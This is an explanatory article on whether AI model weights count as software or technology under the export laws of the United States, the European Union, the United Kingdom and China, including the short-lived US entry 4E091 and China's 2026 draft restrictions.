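# How export law classifies AI model weights: software, technology or data in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

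## What a weight file is and how export control works

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain items leave a country or, in some cases, before a foreign national inside the country sees them. States first wrote these laws for arms and later extended them to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (such as gravity meters and encryption equipment), and to related software and technical information.

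An AI model fits these categories badly. Everything a model has learned in training is stored in a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Governments have had to decide whether sending such a file abroad needs a licence, and if so whether the file counts as a program, technical information or something new. In January 2025 the United States created a list entry for the weights of the largest closed models, meaning those whose developers don't release the weights. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. China's government proposed in October 2026 to restrict the export of large models as technology. The European Union and the United Kingdom have no entry for weights and can restrict their export mainly through rules on what the recipient will do with them.

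### The parts of an AI system

A developer begins with training data, which for a language model means an enormous quantity of text and code. Its researchers also choose an architecture, which sets how many layers of calculation the model has, how large they are and how numbers pass from one to the next. The training code runs the data through that architecture in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each one to improve the model's predictions. A large run can take months, so the program saves the weights at intervals. Engineers call each saved copy a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint can already be a capable model. The final weights usually come from a further round of training that teaches the model to follow instructions.

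Running the model also requires an inference program, which loads the weights onto chips and carries out the arithmetic that the architecture specifies. Most users instead send prompts to a hosted service through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and receive outputs such as text, code or images. The weights stay on the provider's machines.

Export law can treat each of these parts differently. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines weights as the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up the entire working model, which is why most of the legal argument centres on them. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that basic learning algorithms have so many uses that in most cases they escape control, even where the finished model would not. In his account, training data and trained models are more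 likely to be controlled the more deliberately someone has shaped them for one purpose. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a data set, which makes the purpose easier to establish. The purpose of a general-purpose model is much harder to establish, although a buyer may still build it into a weapon or a surveillance system.

The weights are numbers arranged in tables. In a common file format, a short header gives the name, dimensions and number format of each table, and the rest of the file is the numbers, one after another. A table that turns a row of 4,096 numbers into another row of 4,096 holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A large model has many such tables.

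The size of the file is the number of weights (engineers also say parameters) multiplied by the space each one takes. Two trillion parameters make a useful example, because Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a news report on the Chinese draft, gives that as the size above which the draft would restrict a model's export:

- at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight: 2 trillion × 1 byte = 2 terabytes
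- at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight: 2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes

Both files can hold the same model, because developers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, usually with a small loss of quality. Either file fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the larger one in a little under an hour. An online transfer doesn't pass through customs. SIPRI points out that authorities hardly see such transfers and have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove a violation.

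### How a licensing decision runs

The American procedure is the easiest to follow, because the regulator has published it as a sequence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells an exporter in what order to work. Somewhat simplified, the order is this:

1. Do the regulations reach the item at all? Most software and technology that is already public falls outside them, and so do items that belong exclusively to another agency.
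2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry describes an item, often with technical thresholds, and carries an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS, which has a duty to answer. A wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence. An item that the regulations reach but no entry describes gets the label EAR99.
3. Where is it going? Each entry gives its reasons for control. For 6A007, the entry for gravity meters, these are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up each reason against the destination in a table, the Country Chart, and an X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence.
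4. Who will receive it, and what will they do with it? Embargoes and the rules on prohibited recipients and uses apply to every item within the regulations, EAR99 items included.
5. Does a licence exception apply? Exceptions can lift a requirement that comes from the list and the Country Chart. They generally do not lift one that comes from step 4.
6. If a requirement remains, the exporter applies, and BIS grants or refuses the licence.

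Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces the official flow chart on a single page. The chart has four possible outcomes: the regulations do not apply, the exporter needs no licence, an exception covers the shipment, or the exporter must apply for a licence.

Suppose that in December 2026 a US company wants to copy the unpublished weights of a chatbot to its own data centre in France. The regulations apply to the file because it is unpublished, but no entry on the control list names model weights. The file is therefore classified as EAR99, unless the model is what lets a listed item, such as a radar, reach its controlled performance. The Country Chart does not apply to EAR99 items, so the company can send the file without a licence. It would need one if it knew that the recipient would use the model to design missiles, or if the destination were under a comprehensive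 embargo, as Cuba is.

A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. According to SIPRI, such controls typically cover unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. They suit AI models in one respect, because the drafter does not have to describe the model in advance. However, they work only if the exporter or the authority knows about the end use.

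BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a named item for one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. It sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this the first time that Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reported the order's withdrawal on 6 July.

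### Goods, software and technology

Control lists sort items into goods, software and technology, and each entry's code shows which category it belongs to. In the American numbering, the first digit gives the field, such as 4 for computers or 5 for telecommunications and information security. The letter after it gives the kind of item. A, B and C cover goods (finished equipment, the machines that make or test it, and materials), D covers software and E covers technology. For example, encryption equipment is listed under 5A002, encryption software under 5D002 and encryption technology under 5E002. The European and British lists use the same scheme.

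Software and technology have narrower meanings in export law than in ordinary speech. Software means instructions a computer can carry out, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Model weights are a table of learned numbers, which is not obviously either one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added weights to the American control list as technology, under the code 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records the removal of that entry on 19 November 2026.

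An item's category affects, among other things, the test it must meet to be controlled. Control lists name some software directly and cover other software if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required", meaning it is what lets the listed item reach its controlled performance. If an engineer adapts an open chatbot to help operate a listed radar, the adapted model might well count as specially designed software. It would count as required technology only if the radar's controlled performance came from the model.

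The exemptions for software and technology also differ. SIPRI lists a general exemption for software that anyone can buy at retail without restrictions, and a technology exemption for information that amounts to basic scientific research. Both software and technology are generally exempt if they are in the public domain.

Under American rules, letting a foreign national see or obtain controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and they call the act of showing or handing over the material a release. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that the machine executes. Suppose a laboratory in California gives an engineer from India, who holds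 no US residence permit, access to a controlled weight file. If the file is technology, the laboratory has exported it to India, even if no copy leaves the building. If the law treated the file like object code, there would be no export until a copy went abroad. According to the essay, weights probably count as technology when staff work directly with them.

### Where the lists come from

Much of the text of these lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and most EU states, but not China. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. Its arms list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), and its dual-use list has software and technology headings for each field.

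The Wassenaar lists have no legal force of their own, so each government has to write them into national law. The EU merges the dual-use list with the lists of similar groups for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological items, in an annex to a regulation that applies in every member state. Britain kept that structure when it left the EU. The United States puts the Wassenaar entries in its Commerce Control List and adds others on its own authority, such as 4E091. SIPRI notes that some states read "specially designed" more strictly than others, so two members can treat the same file differently.

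These are the authorities that an exporter of weights would deal with:

- United States: BIS keeps the Commerce Control List and issues licences.
- European Union: the European Commission updates the common list, and national authorities, such as BAFA in Germany, issue licences.
- United Kingdom: the Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, handles licences.
- China: the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles licences and, with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), keeps the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export.

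China's catalogue works differently from a Wassenaar list. CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), shows that one part lists technologies that nobody may export and a much longer part lists restricted ones. The restricted technologies need a licence, as CGTN (2025) reported from the state news agency Xinhua. Some have little to do with weapons, such as the methods for making lithium-ion batteries added in July 2025. China also keeps a dual-use list under its Export Control Law, for which the commerce ministry and the customs administration publish a yearly licensing schedule, 商务部's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). A notice from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue and already requires exporters to register before they transfer any of them.

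The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Does a control list name weights? | What can still require a licence or other step? | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No; 4E091 came off the list on 19 November 2026 | A prohibited end use or recipient, an embargoed destination, an is-informed letter, or a link to another listed item | Outside the EAR once published |
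| European Union | No | A catch-all control on end use, or a link to another listed item | Generally exempt as public domain |
| United Kingdom | No | A catch-all control on end use, or a link to another listed item | Generally exempt as public domain |
| China | Draft of 16 October 2026 would restrict models above 2 trillion parameters | Registration before export of any technology in the draft, in force since 16 October 2026 | Draft leaves out models already open and promises automatic licences for later open releases |

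## Whether weights fit the definitions of software and technology

In December 2026, none of the four jurisdictions had a list entry in force for weights. The definitions of software and technology still matter because the entries for items such as missiles, radars and hacking tools also cover related software and technology. A weight file can fall under one of those entries only if it counts as software or technology.

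In the United States, the definitions also determine whether the export regulations apply to a weight file at all. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the regulations. A weight file that was neither software nor technology would therefore not even be EAR99. The rules on prohibited end uses would not cover it, and BIS could not restrict it with an is-informed letter, since those letters concern items subject to the regulations. Chinese law uses the word "technology" more broadly, so the rest of this section mainly covers the other three systems.

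### What the texts say

The American, European and British definitions all follow the Wassenaar lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) gives these meanings:

- Program: a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into such a form.
- Software: "one or more programs or microprograms fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A microprogram is a sequence of elementary instructions in a special storage.
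- Source code: a "convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form. Object code is the executable form that results.
- Technology: "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". It takes the form of technical data or of technical assistance, such as training and consulting.
- Technical data: technology in recorded form, on paper or on media such as disk and tape. The examples include "models" and "tables", along with blueprints, formulae, engineering designs and manuals.
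- Required: only the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

Development covers every stage before serial production, including design. Production runs from manufacture to testing and quality assurance. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Wassenaar Arrangement has amended its lists since 2022, most recently in December 2025, according to its *Control Lists* page.

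The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* and the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) define software in almost the same words. Their definitions of technology differ more.

| Text | What the information must be for | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | Development, production or use of "a product" | Blueprints, models, tables and the rest of the list above |
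| United States | The same, or operation, installation, maintenance or repair taken singly, of "an item" | Also photographs, computer-aided design files and what a person learns by looking |
| European Union | Development, production or use of goods or software | Also algorithms, since November 2025 |
| United Kingdom (military list) | Development, production or use of goods or software | Also algorithms and source code |

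The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) notes that the EU added "algorithms" to its examples of technical data. The change took effect with the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025). It helps support treating a model's architecture as technology, but adds little for the weights, which already fit the example of a table. The UK's mention of source code creates an overlap between technology and software, because source code can be converted into executable form and so also meets the definition of a program.

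The difference between "an item" in the American definition of technology and "goods or software" in the European and British definitions matters more. In American law an item can itself be technology, so information that helps someone make more technology still qualifies. Under the European and British wording, if the next model's weights are technology, an earlier model's weights do not count as technology merely because they help to produce them.

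### The argument over software

The argument that weights are software starts from how a model runs. The inference program cannot produce an answer without loading the weights and computing with them. The same program can run a chatbot or a translation model, depending on which weights it loads.

In a model with two weights, the program might multiply two inputs by the weights and add the results. If the weight file holds 0.8 and −0.3, inputs of 10 and 5 give 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. If the file holds 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the same program gives 5.5 for the same inputs. The two models differ only in the weight file, so a lawyer who looks at function will want to call the file software.

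The definition also covers instructions that someone can convert into executable form. A programmer could write "multiply the first input by 0.8" into a program, making the weight part of an instruction. Compilers can build the weights of large models into instructions in the same way.

The objection to classifying weights as software is that a weights file contains no instructions. The program tells the computer to multiply, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies, or operands. A payroll program similarly needs a table of salaries to do anything useful, but nobody would call the table a program. The argument that weights are software because they can be converted into a program has the same problem. A program has to be a sequence of instructions, and a compiler can't get the order of the calculations from the weights alone. It also needs the model's architecture.

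Other parts of the Wassenaar text support the objection. The definition of a digital computer distinguishes data from the stored sequence of instructions that processes it. The definition of "user-accessible programmability" covers a user's ability to insert or replace programs but excludes "the setting of function controls including entry of parameters". Engineers also call weights parameters, although the drafters presumably had machine settings in mind. The lists also have a separate term, "library", for one kind of useful data that is not a program, a collection of technical information that improves the performance of equipment when someone refers to it.

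The objection fits the wording of the definition better than the functional argument does. The functional argument explains why people want to treat weights as software, but it would extend the definition to anything a program depends on, including salary tables and maps. The argument is much stronger when the weights and the program are combined in one file.

### The argument over technology, and the missing product

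Weights easily take the form of technical data, since they are tables stored on a disk and are together commonly called a model. SIPRI concludes that the Wassenaar wording could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models. Mayer Brown notes in a footnote that the word "models" has been in the American definition since at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind. Listed alongside blueprints and diagrams, the word more naturally means a physical model or a mathematical description of a machine.

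The age of the word does not settle much, since laws often cover things that their drafters never saw and "tables" needs no reinterpretation. In any case the list gives only the forms that technology can take. A bus timetable is also a table. To be technology, information has to be necessary for the development, production or use of some product, so anyone who calls weights technology ought to be able to name the product. (Copyright and privacy rulings on whether weights contain their training data address a different issue.)

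If weights are technology, the product they are information about is most obviously the finished system, such as a chatbot. Anyone who has the architecture and an inference program still needs the weights to operate the system, and copying the weights to a new machine is arguably a way of producing another one. But the weights already make up most of the system. An airline can't operate a jet engine without its turbine blades, yet the blades are components of the engine, not information about it. A defender of the technology label can reply that a weight file, unlike a blade, is information in the ordinary sense and does nothing until combined with other things. This reply is reasonable, but it stretches "information about a product" to include the product's own contents.

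Even if this argument succeeds, it has little practical effect. The Wassenaar lists' General Technology Note exempts the minimum technology necessary to install, operate or repair an uncontrolled item, such as an ordinary chatbot.

Weights fit the definition of technology better when the product is the next model, because that model is separate from them. A developer can fine-tune existing weights into a new model, or train a new model on answers the old one generates. But the weights may not be "necessary", since the developer could often have started from another model or from nothing. And because no control list covers the next chatbot, technology for developing it would not be controlled under those lists.

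The definition of technology fits weights best when the product is a weapon or another listed item and the weights supply its performance. Few weight files meet that description. BIS did not have to decide which product the weights relate to when it created ECCN 4E091, because that entry listed the weights themselves.

American commentators on the Anthropic letter mostly did not discuss the product. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". He was comparing them with a model's outputs and with remote access to a model, and of the three, weights are the easiest to recognise as something one party transfers to another. He adds that a control on weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the file. It would mainly affect the developer's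 own foreign staff, and in the short term might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The Harvard Law Review essay agrees in a footnote, but it cites only Rozenshtein for the point, so the two are not independent opinions. The reasoning is also quick. Weights and architecture together make a complete working model, which suggests that they are a product rather than the information needed to make or use one.

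Mayer Brown notes that the letter identifies no item for whose development, production or use the models are needed, though the firm is discussing the models that the letter covered, not weights in general. It also contrasts the statute, which defines technology as "necessary" information, with the EAR, which it says use "required". But the EAR use both words. "Necessary" is part of the definition of technology, and "required" is the narrower test for the technology that a list entry controls. The models would therefore only have to be "necessary" to count as technology, but without a named product it is hard to say that they are.

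### "Specially designed" and "required"

The American regulations illustrate "required" with a hypothetical product X that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Production technologies A, B and C allow a factory to make X at up to 399 MHz. Adding D and E lets the factory reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required". The exporter does not need a licence under that entry to send A, B and C, although nobody could make the controlled product without them.

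The test therefore depends on whether an item makes the difference between meeting and missing the listed performance threshold. An engineer could check this for a neural network in a radar by running the radar with and without the network. The network is a good candidate for "required" if the radar reaches the listed performance only with it installed, but not if the radar reaches that performance without it.

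"Specially designed" depends more on how the software was developed. The Wassenaar lists use the phrase often but do not define it, which helps explain why states apply it differently. The American definition has two stages. Software is provisionally specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, or if it is for use in or with a listed item. Releases then exclude some of this software. One covers software that its makers developed for general purposes, without a particular commodity or type of commodity in mind. Another covers software that they knew would serve both listed and unlisted items. The maker has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts.

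The regulations also explain why a garage door opener is not specially designed for setting off explosives. Someone could use its electrical signal to trigger a charge, but its range is short and its encoding is simple, so it lacks the properties that make detonation equipment work.

These releases apply to software and parts, but not to technology. Weights classed as software are therefore subject to a wider test with several releases, while weights classed as technology are subject only to the narrower test. The difference is smaller in American law than elsewhere, because the EAR apply "required" to software as well as technology wherever an entry uses the word.

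SIPRI proposes looking for evidence at each stage of a model's development. Developers set goals, gather and prepare data, choose a learning method and any classifiers (algorithms that sort inputs into categories), and then train the weights. Suppose the developers want to tell tanks from lorries in infrared images, use labelled pictures of military vehicles as data, and add a classifier for vehicle types. These choices point to a military purpose before anyone has examined the weights. Evidence about goals bears mainly on "specially designed". Measured performance seems more useful for "required", since a network built for a listed item may contribute nothing to that item's controlled performance.

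SIPRI would also ask whether the model lets a system perform tasks with a high potential for misuse, such as violations of human rights. Neither test includes this question, though it is sensible to consider before granting a licence. SIPRI says that its indicators do not replace the ordinary assessment of an item, and recommends that governments publish guidance on when a model meets either test.

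### Five cases

A bare weight file from a general chatbot fits the definition of software poorly, because it holds only numbers and a short header. Some older file formats also store instructions for rebuilding the tables of numbers when someone opens the file, but those instructions do not run the model. Technology fits better, subject to the doubt about the product. BIS took that view in 2025, and an American company would be unwise to assume the opposite. If weights are technology, the file is EAR99 unless a listed item depends on it. Giving a copy to a foreign engineer inside the United States is a deemed export, but it seldom needs a licence while no entry covers the file. In the EU and the UK, only the catch-all controls can apply. A ruling that weights were neither software nor technology would put those in doubt too, because they too cover only goods, software and technology.

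If the developer packs the same weights and an inference program into a single executable, as some open-model projects do, the file is software because it contains instructions that a computer can carry out. It is also object code, because a compiler has already translated those instructions. The US deemed-export rule excludes object code, so on a literal reading, no export occurs when an engineer from India receives the executable in California, although it contains the same weights as the bare file. Sending either file to India is still an export.

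BIS could reasonably answer that the weights inside the executable are still technology if they were technology before, and that a person who can copy them out has obtained them. Otherwise any developer could escape the rule by repackaging the file. Standard tools can often extract weights from such a package in minutes, whereas recovering source code from object code is difficult and inefficient, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. However, the regulations do not state this position explicitly, and a licence requirement that depends on whether someone has bundled two files is an awkward basis for a company's access policy.

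An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. In a common method, the developer keeps a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights unchanged and trains two thin tables, of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096. The program multiplies the thin tables together and adds the result to the original. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full table. An adapter contains no instructions and does nothing without its base model, so it is not software in its own right. It fits the definition of technology more convincingly than a complete weight file does, because there is an obvious separate product, the adapted model. Under the American definition, a change to the design of an existing item creates a new item, and the information for the change is technology for the new item.

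Whether the adapter is controlled depends on what the adapted model is used for. If the model answers customer complaints, the adapter is uncontrolled. If the model lets a listed radar reach its controlled performance, and the open base model alone does not, then the base model corresponds to A, B and C in the 400 MHz example and the adapter to D. The exporter then needs a licence for the adapter, but anyone can still download the far larger base model.

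A network that steers a missile onto its target is the easiest case. The developers built it for one listed weapon, so it is "specially designed" if it is software. The missile's accuracy depends on it, so it is "required" if it is technology. An exporter in the EU or the UK therefore needs a licence either way, under the arms-list entry for software or the one for technology. In the United States, a network for a military missile comes under the State Department's arms regulations rather than the EAR. The weights can count as technology because the missile is a separate product and its maker needs them to produce it. This weakens any argument that the network is only stored data, like the terrain maps that some navigation systems consult.

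A general chatbot that can also write attack code is much harder to classify. The Wassenaar lists define "intrusion software", roughly, as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take or alter data or to run outside instructions. Entry 4.D.4 controls software for generating or delivering intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c controls technology for developing it. The lists do not control intrusion software itself because, according to Wassenaar Arrangement slides on changes to the lists, every instance is different and any infected computer that crossed a border could become an export violation.

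A chatbot that writes working attack code generates intrusion software, so control depends on whether it was "specially designed" to do so. Its developers built it for many purposes, which counts against control in all three systems. The comparison with the garage door opener helps them less than it first seems to, because the opener lacked the performance of real detonation equipment, while a capable model may well perform like a real attack tool. An American developer would have to rely on the general-purpose release and on its own records, which would support it less if it had fine-tuned the model to write exploits or sold it for that purpose. It is also uncertain how the release applies to a program that writes other programs, because the release's examples are aircraft and machine tools.

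The technology entry is a poor fit for the weights. A lathe can make a controlled part without being information about that part, and the chatbot can likewise write the attack code without being information about it. An individual answer that explains how to defeat a particular protection is more likely to count as technology, as Rozenshtein argues. An article in Just Security holds that frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information.

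When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it cited the risk of military-intelligence use and its statutory power over emerging technology, and did not rely on either cyber entry. Anthropic answered that a tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. That is a reason to doubt that the control would achieve much, but it would not settle a classification under the list, because technology D in the 400 MHz example is "required" even if several other companies have it.

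## The US list entry for weights, 2025 to 2026

BIS avoided the argument over software and technology by giving weights their own list entry, ECCN 4E091. It created the entry in the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion), which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced AI chips. It required a licence to send them to any country and capped the computing power that most countries could receive. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

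### The wording of the entry

The heading of 4E091 reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" A technical note defines parameters as "any value learned during training" and gives model weights as another name for them. Its examples include network weights and biases (a bias is a learned number that a layer adds to its result).

The entry therefore covered only the weight file. Architectures, training code and inference programs stayed off the list. BIS reasoned that basic architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while producing a new set of weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

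The E in 4E091 classifies model weights as technology. BIS was not entirely consistent about this. Its explanation of the rule describes AI models as "software programs" and weights as numbers inside them that training adjusts, while the entry itself refers to the technology specified by 4E091. The two descriptions are compatible if the program is software and the weights are information it uses, but BIS doesn't make that argument in the passage introducing the entry.

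Classifying weights as technology brought them under the deemed-export rule, but BIS considerably limited the effect. The entry's main control, a regional-stability licence requirement, did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured places. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without needing a licence under that requirement. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so BIS would have had little reason to write this exemption if it had thought of weights as object code.

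4E091 also differed from most technology entries because it was not limited to technology "required" for a listed product. The neighbouring entry 4E001 has that limit because it covers technology "according to the General Technology Note". 4E091 had no such wording, and the list had no entry for the finished AI model as software. 4E091 controlled the weights from any large enough training run, whatever the model did, unless one of the entry's exclusions applied.

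### Counting to 10^26

Operations used in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the threshold, but those used to collect and curate the data did not. BIS illustrated the count with a single layer of N weights. Passing one piece of training data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations.

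The same formula gives a rough idea of scale for a language model. Suppose that a model has one trillion weights and uses all of them once for each token, meaning a word or part of a word:

- 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion tokens

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so they would need more text to reach the threshold.

The time depends on the number of chips and on how fast they work in practice. For 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

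- 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

With 10,000 of the same chips, the run would take about 290 days. BIS notes that developers of advanced models fix a compute budget at the outset, so a developer would normally know the total compute before training started. That is a practical advantage over a threshold based on what the model can do once trained. BIS accepted that compute was only a proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures.

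Two further provisions complicated the count. The first applied to models trained on another model's answers. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be well under the threshold on its own. If it learned mainly from the unpublished answers of a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25, the combined count would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, and its weights would be controlled.

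The other provision allowed the threshold to rise. The entry excluded open weights, as well as closed models trained with fewer operations than needed to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be controlled. BIS argued that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one available for download. The argument is sensible, but the exclusion meant that a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations could not classify it from the compute total alone. The developer would have to rely on published guidance, on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or on a ruling from BIS.

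The text also had at least one discrepancy. For models built by further training open weights, BIS's explanation allowed up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations before control applied, while the entry itself allowed 2.5 × 10^25. Both included a higher alternative limit, calculated as a percentage. The entry is the binding text, so its larger number would have applied.

### Who would have needed a licence

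The entry required a licence for exports to every destination, including allies, and for transfers between parties within a single foreign country. BIS then relaxed this for companies headquartered in 19 places. Ten were in the EU (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the other nine were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

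For these companies the rule created a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let them receive controlled weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. They had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. For example, an American developer could have copied its weights to its own data centre in India if the site met those conditions.

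The developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to an Indian company, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it reason not to. The treatment depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so the French subsidiary of a Chinese company would have faced the same presumption as its parent.

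BIS gave two reasons for such a strict policy. A single diversion could do extreme harm, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights would permanently have the model's full capabilities. And since anyone can copy the weights with ordinary computer equipment, officials could hardly stop their spread after a leak.

### Models trained abroad and in the cloud

American export law normally reaches foreign-made goods only in particular circumstances. A foreign direct product rule is one of them. It brings an item made abroad under the American regulations because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS wrote one for weights, which worked like this:

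1. A developer trains a model outside the United States, using enough compute for its weights to meet the description in 4E091.
2. The data centre, or a major component of it such as its chips or servers, is itself subject to the American regulations and listed in one of nine entries for advanced computing equipment.
3. The resulting weights are then subject to the regulations wherever they go, and the licence rules for 4E091 apply.

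In effect, the rule treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. BIS considered advanced chips necessary to train such a model, and had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The rule still covered foreign-made weights after fine-tuning or quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits), so a developer could not avoid it by doing that work on other equipment.

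The entry could severely restrict companies in friendly countries. Poland, for example, was not among the 19 places. If a Polish company had trained a model above the threshold in Warsaw on chips subject to US export controls, it would have needed a US licence to give the weights to another Polish company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The company could still have published the weights online, because the entry did not cover published weights.

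BIS also added a warning for cloud providers to its list of "red flags", circumstances that should lead an exporter to ask further questions before going ahead. The warning applied when a provider helped to train a model above the threshold for a customer with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the 19 places. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

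The entry for weights mattered because BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The entry let BIS object to the weights produced with a computing service, even though it could not easily object to the service itself. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that the entry and its presumption about exports effectively restricted some cloud services for Chinese customers, and that the end of the rule appeared to reopen this gap in the controls.

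### The case for the entry, and the objections

BIS presented the controls on weights and chips as parts of one policy. A hostile government that could not get the weights would have to train its own model, which it could not do without the chips. BIS cited US intelligence and homeland-security assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It was particularly concerned about direct possession of the weights, because a developer's safeguards are easier to remove from a copy of the model than through a hosted service.

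BIS chose 10^26 partly because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so it thought that controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation to lower the barriers to dangerous uses significantly. Delaying the spread of each new generation would also give governments time to understand its risks and develop safeguards. The rule placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs, so foreign customers could keep using the models that way.

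Much of this reasoning is about theft, which a licence requirement does not directly prevent. BIS also assessed that developers already tightly controlled their most advanced closed weights. Few were likely to give them to a foreign customer, so the entry would have mattered most for developers' own data centres abroad, where it imposed security conditions, and for models trained on foreign or rented computers.

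The objections were mostly about the rest of the rule. Nvidia, whose chips the rule affected most, argued that it would damage American competitiveness. The European Commission protested against limits on chip supplies to the 17 of the 27 EU members that were missing from the favoured list. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American partners and allies over the rule's impact.

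When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it made the same complaints. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that the Commerce Department cited "burdensome" regulatory requirements and the downgrading of dozens of countries to second-tier status. Neither complaint was mainly about weights, since few companies had weights above the threshold to export and the country caps applied to chips. But the country tiers did affect weights, and the Polish example suggests that allies would have had good reason to object to the foreign direct product rule if more of them had been training models of that size.

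### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted that the earlier export rules stayed in force and that the department planned a formal rescission and a replacement. The rescission came 18 months later.

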